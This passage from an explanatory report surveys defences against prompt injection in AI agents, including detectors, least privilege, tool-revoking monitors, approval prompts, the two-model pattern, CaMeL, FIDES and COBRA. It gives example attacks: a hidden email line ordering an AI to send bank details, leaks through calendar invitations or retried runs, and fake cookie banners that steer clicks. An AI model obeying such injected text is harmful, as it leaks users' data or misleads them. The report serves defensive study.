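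An attacker who can test attacks automatically can easily make 93 queries, but a criminal who has to send each attempt to a real accounts department, without seeing the summary, might give up or get caught much earlier. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attacks, and they deliberately did not examine how hard each defence was to break. None of these experiments measured whether a defence reduced real victims' losses.

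Defenders also object that adaptive tests assume too much. The SecAlign paper notes that real attackers typically can't inspect a model's weights, and Nasr's team assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power. Where researchers tested the effect of keeping a defence secret, secrecy helped, but not much. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge. The human competitors also succeeded without knowing which defences, if any, were in place.

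An attacker who can't query the target can refine an attack on another model. In the web-agent study, pages revised against Qwen succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on agents based on two other models. It is unclear how much of this success came from the revisions, because the study's main results don't include the original pages' success rate on those models without any defence. However, most injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were fixed text that many sites had copied. For attackers like these, results from fixed attacks are a reasonable guide, as long as the test includes the text these attackers use.

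The developers of Meta-SecAlign recommend combining it with detectors and other protections, and Nasr's team tested several such combinations. Adding PIGuard cut the search's success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 96% of scenarios to 64%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 38%. With PIGuard on the ordinary Llama, the search succeeded in 61% of scenarios, so the special training added nothing to the detector's protection except that the search needed more queries. The training did help when combined with MELON, where the search succeeded in 84% of scenarios against Meta-SecAlign and 95% against the ordinary Llama.

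As with Anthropic's two layers, the benefit depends on how much the layers differ in which attacks they miss. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that get past all of them, and most of the layers in these tests are language models.

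## System designs that limit what injected text can do

Some designs assume that an attack will sometimes mislead the model, and use ordinary software to restrict what can happen next, whereas model-level defences depend on the model recognising or ignoring the attack. David C recommends designs that impose these software restrictions because prompt injection may never be fully preventable. One rule David C cites, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

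The rule is too strict for many ordinary requests. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email and put the meeting in their calendar. The email is from a supplier and proposes a meeting at the supplier's office on Thursday at 10:00. A stranger can't write in the user's calendar, so under this rule the assistant couldn't either. The designs in this section relax the rule in different ways. To compare them, suppose the email also contains a hidden line telling any AI system to send the user's bank details to an attacker.

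### Taking tools away

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Here, the assistant needs to read one email and create one calendar entry. If it has no tools for sending mail or fetching web pages, it can't use them to send the bank details. But many calendars email an invitation to every participant, so the assistant could still leak the details by creating an entry that lists the attacker as a participant and includes the details in the description.

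An operator can also withdraw tools partway through a task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that follow a fixed plan while a separate program, the monitor, allows or denies each tool call. It compares such an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one.

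Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that the agent is secure in this sense if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, at a moment that does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Revoking the tools later isn't enough. If the agent reads the email and then the bank details before losing its sending tool, the injected call can come just before the tool is revoked. Revoking the tool between the two reads can also fail, because the agent may remember private data from an earlier session.

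In the example, the monitor would have to revoke the calendar tool too, because that tool can send invitations. The user would get a summary but no calendar entry. Dongol notes that a monitor denying every call would also count as secure, so developers must test usefulness separately.

### Asking the user first

The operator could instead keep the calendar tool and require the user's approval, but the protection depends on what the approval covers. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, and the approval covers the next use of the sending tool. An injection can use that approval to send private data, after which the monitor denies the real reply because the approval has been used. If the approval covers only the exact message, the monitor denies any injected message that differs from it. The approval request for a calendar entry should therefore show the whole entry,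 including the participants.

Permission prompts help only if people read them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this number alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

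The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, but it relies on a classifier and offers no guarantees.

People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They saw few prompts, all in plain language, which may explain the difference from Anthropic's result. However, no attacker was involved in the study, and an attacker might choose actions that look more harmless.

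Two other studies suggest how prompts fail in practice:

- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear what a command would do.
- *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% approved more.

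Operators can reduce the number of permission prompts with a sandbox, a restricted environment in which an agent can reach only certain files and network addresses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Operators can also ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but the higher rate suggests that they read the plans.

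### A planner that never reads the email

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model, or planner, has the tools but reads only the user's request. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between them and stores it in variables, so that the planner works with the names of the variables and not their contents. The example then takes five steps:

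1. The planner calls the mail tool, and the software stores the result as *email*.
2. The planner requests a summary of *email* from the quarantined model, and the software stores the answer as *summary*.
3. The planner requests the date, time, place and participants, which the software stores as *meeting*.
4. The planner calls the calendar tool with *meeting*, and the software fills in the details.
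5. The software shows *summary* to the user.

The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. Even if this model copies the line into *summary*, the planner never reads it.

However, the quarantined model can still give wrong answers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that drafts a reply in this way. The draft could contain sensitive data or new injections aimed at the user's colleagues. In the calendar example, the quarantined model could add the attacker to the participants, and the calendar tool would send the attacker an invitation.

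### CaMeL: a fixed program and labelled data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds restrictions on the data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs this program and attaches two labels to every value, one recording its sources and the other recording who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies.

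If only the user and the supplier may read the email, the same limit applies to details extracted from it. A suitable policy would therefore block an invitation that sends those details to a third address. If the attacker is the supplier, the policy would allow an invitation to the supplier's address, but the invitation would contain only information from the attacker's own email.

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, define this as the planner fixing which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. No text in the email can add a call to the program. The policies are meant to guarantee, in addition, that no call uses data in a forbidden way. Together these guarantees assume that:

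- the user's request is trustworthy and the planner turns it into a suitable program;
- the tools attach correct labels to the data they return;
- the interpreter carries those labels through every calculation;
- the policies forbid every harmful use of the data.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always carry the labels correctly. Suppose a program starts with two public variables, A and B, both true. If the user's bank balance is above 10,000, the program sets A to false. If A is still true, it then sets B to false. B therefore reveals whether the balance is above 10,000, because it stays true only in that case. B still keeps its public label, because CaMeL doesn't account for changes that the program skipped.

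An email can't make the planner write such a program, because the planner finishes before the system reads the email. The planner could only write one by accident. Garby and colleagues also found a leak in the software that restarts CaMeL after a failed run. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, proves control-flow integrity for its own design, but that design inherits both problems.

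Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no general proof that its tracking is correct. They built a small programming language for agents and gave such a proof for it. An agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

In papers testing their own designs, *Kairos* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026), other teams also compare CaMeL with an undefended agent on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks.

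| Test | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Attacks that succeeded: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos, one of three models | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| AgentSys, GPT-4o mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 0% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks and stopped all 629 attacks. All three teams promote competing designs and may have spent less effort tuning CaMeL than tuning their own. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policies halved the share of the banking tasks it completed.

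### FIDES: labels that follow the conversation

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but lets the planner choose one step at a time. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Text that combines trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cho may read one document, and Ana, Cho and Dana may read another, only Ana and Cho may read a summary of both.

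The policies follow two basic rules: an action with serious consequences requires trusted input, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. An ordinary assistant with these rules would fail at the example task because reading the email would make its whole conversation untrusted, and the policy would then block the calendar tool. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted data into variables, as in the two-model pattern, while the planner still sees trusted results.

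Sometimes the planner needs information from the email, such as whether it mentions a meeting. FIDES can query the quarantined model and restrict its answer to yes or no. A policy may let the planner read this answer, because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the planner requests the details, which stay in a variable, and calls the calendar tool. The decision to call the tool then depends on at most one bit from the email, although the meeting details come entirely from the email.

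FIDES guarantees that every tool call satisfies the policies, given the labels. It can also guarantee a property called explicit secrecy. Write g for the combined effect of a run's tool calls on the stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same to the attacker.

The attacker therefore can't learn a secret from the contents of the calls, but might learn something from which calls the agent makes. For example, if an assistant accepts invitations only when a private calendar is free, each acceptance reveals a free slot. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing. It assumes that the labels are correct and that the user request, model and tool descriptions are trustworthy. The proof also treats the model as deterministic.

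Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The basic planner in the table reads all data directly. The last column gives the number of successful attacks, excluding cases the team thought AgentDojo had misjudged.

| Planner | Policies | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
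| Basic | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four groups, task completion falls from 84% with no defence to 50% with FIDES and its policies. Adding the policies to the basic planner would reduce it to 42%, so FIDES recovers part of the loss. A stronger model helps, and with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES without policies completed only about 6 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic planner.

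The team used one fixed attack, which would be weak evidence that a detector works. This matters less for these policies because they depend on the source of the text, which doesn't change when an attacker rewords an injection. The labels are a bigger concern. The team marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack in the test could arrive in data marked as trusted. Operators can't label data this way because they don't have a list of future attacks.

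### Why the calendar entry can still be wrong

If the hidden line states only that the meeting has moved to Friday at 15:00, the quarantined model may extract that time, much as the summariser in Forcepoint's tests repeated a false date. In the two-model pattern, the software then passes the time to the calendar tool. In CaMeL, the calendar entry goes only to the user, so a policy about who may read the data would not block it. FIDES allows the call if its policy accepts untrusted details. The user could therefore turn up on the wrong day even though each system's guarantees held.

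The developers of these systems acknowledge this limit. Costa and colleagues note that an email could lead the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. They treat answers to the user as harmless, so FIDES normally checks its policies only before tool calls. Some of the attacks they excluded from their count changed text without altering the agent's actions or leaking anything. Such attacks are the main danger for someone who relies on a summary. Dongol's proofs also do not cover attacks that make an agent act without revealing a secret.

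Restricting the format of the answer gives the attacker less choice. If meetings must start on the hour or half-hour between 9:00 and 16:30 on one of the next 20 working days, there are 16 × 20 = 320 possible times, or about 8.3 bits. That is too little to hold a command, but the attacker could still make the system choose one of the 319 wrong times. The place is harder to restrict, because it may be any address or a link to a video call. An attacker could supply a link to a fake login page, which the user would find in their own calendar on the day of the meeting.

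Costa and colleagues mention a stricter policy that requires the details themselves to be trusted. It would block the false time from the calendar, but it would also block every genuine time from an outside sender.

If an approval prompt showed the proposed entry next to the visible email, the user could spot the hidden change of day, but the comparison would not reveal a false day that the supplier had written openly.

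### Choosing the wrong branch of a safe plan

False content can also affect which actions an agent takes. If the quarantined model wrongly classifies an email as containing no meeting, FIDES creates no entry. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering, because the attacker influences which of the planner's prewritten branches the agent follows.

In one design for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, the planner can't see the screen, so it must write instructions in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner. An attacker can design an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner, and the agent clicks on it. The click follows the plan, but it opens the attacker's website. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the same click might close a banner, log in or delete a file, depending on its position.

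In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on 101 tasks. It succeeded 94.4% of the time against ordinary agents and 89.5% against agents with separate planning and reading models, so the separation gave almost no protection. Their design, COBRA, also limits in advance which destinations and values each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to 0% while keeping 97% of the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks. This result is promising, but the same team designed both the test and the defence.

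### What the restrictions cost

The loss of completed tasks is partly deliberate. In AgentDojo, about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks require the agent to choose its actions after reading some data. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these because it can't distinguish a real bill from an attacker's. In the workspace group, which covers tasks such as email and calendars, only 5% of tasks require the agent to choose its actions after reading data, and FIDES loses much less there.

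Planning everything in advance is harder when an agent's environment changes. In the computer-use study, plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents. *AgentDyn* (2026), a test with more changeable tasks, found that GPT-4o agents completed far fewer tasks with any of the defences tested than with none, so AgentDojo may understate how much defences reduce performance.

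Somebody also has to write the policies and label the data. An email's recipient list suggests who may read it, although someone may have shared the message more widely. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could mark a document as trusted once an injection detector has passed it, but they warn that this weakens the guarantee, because an attacker would then only need to fool the detector.

Yan tested whether ordinary users could write the rules. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still required an approval prompt. When the assistant asked about actions that went beyond its instructions, they approved 67% of them. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with 59.6% for people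 who had no rules and decided on each action individually. Yan recruited some participants only for the group with rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways.
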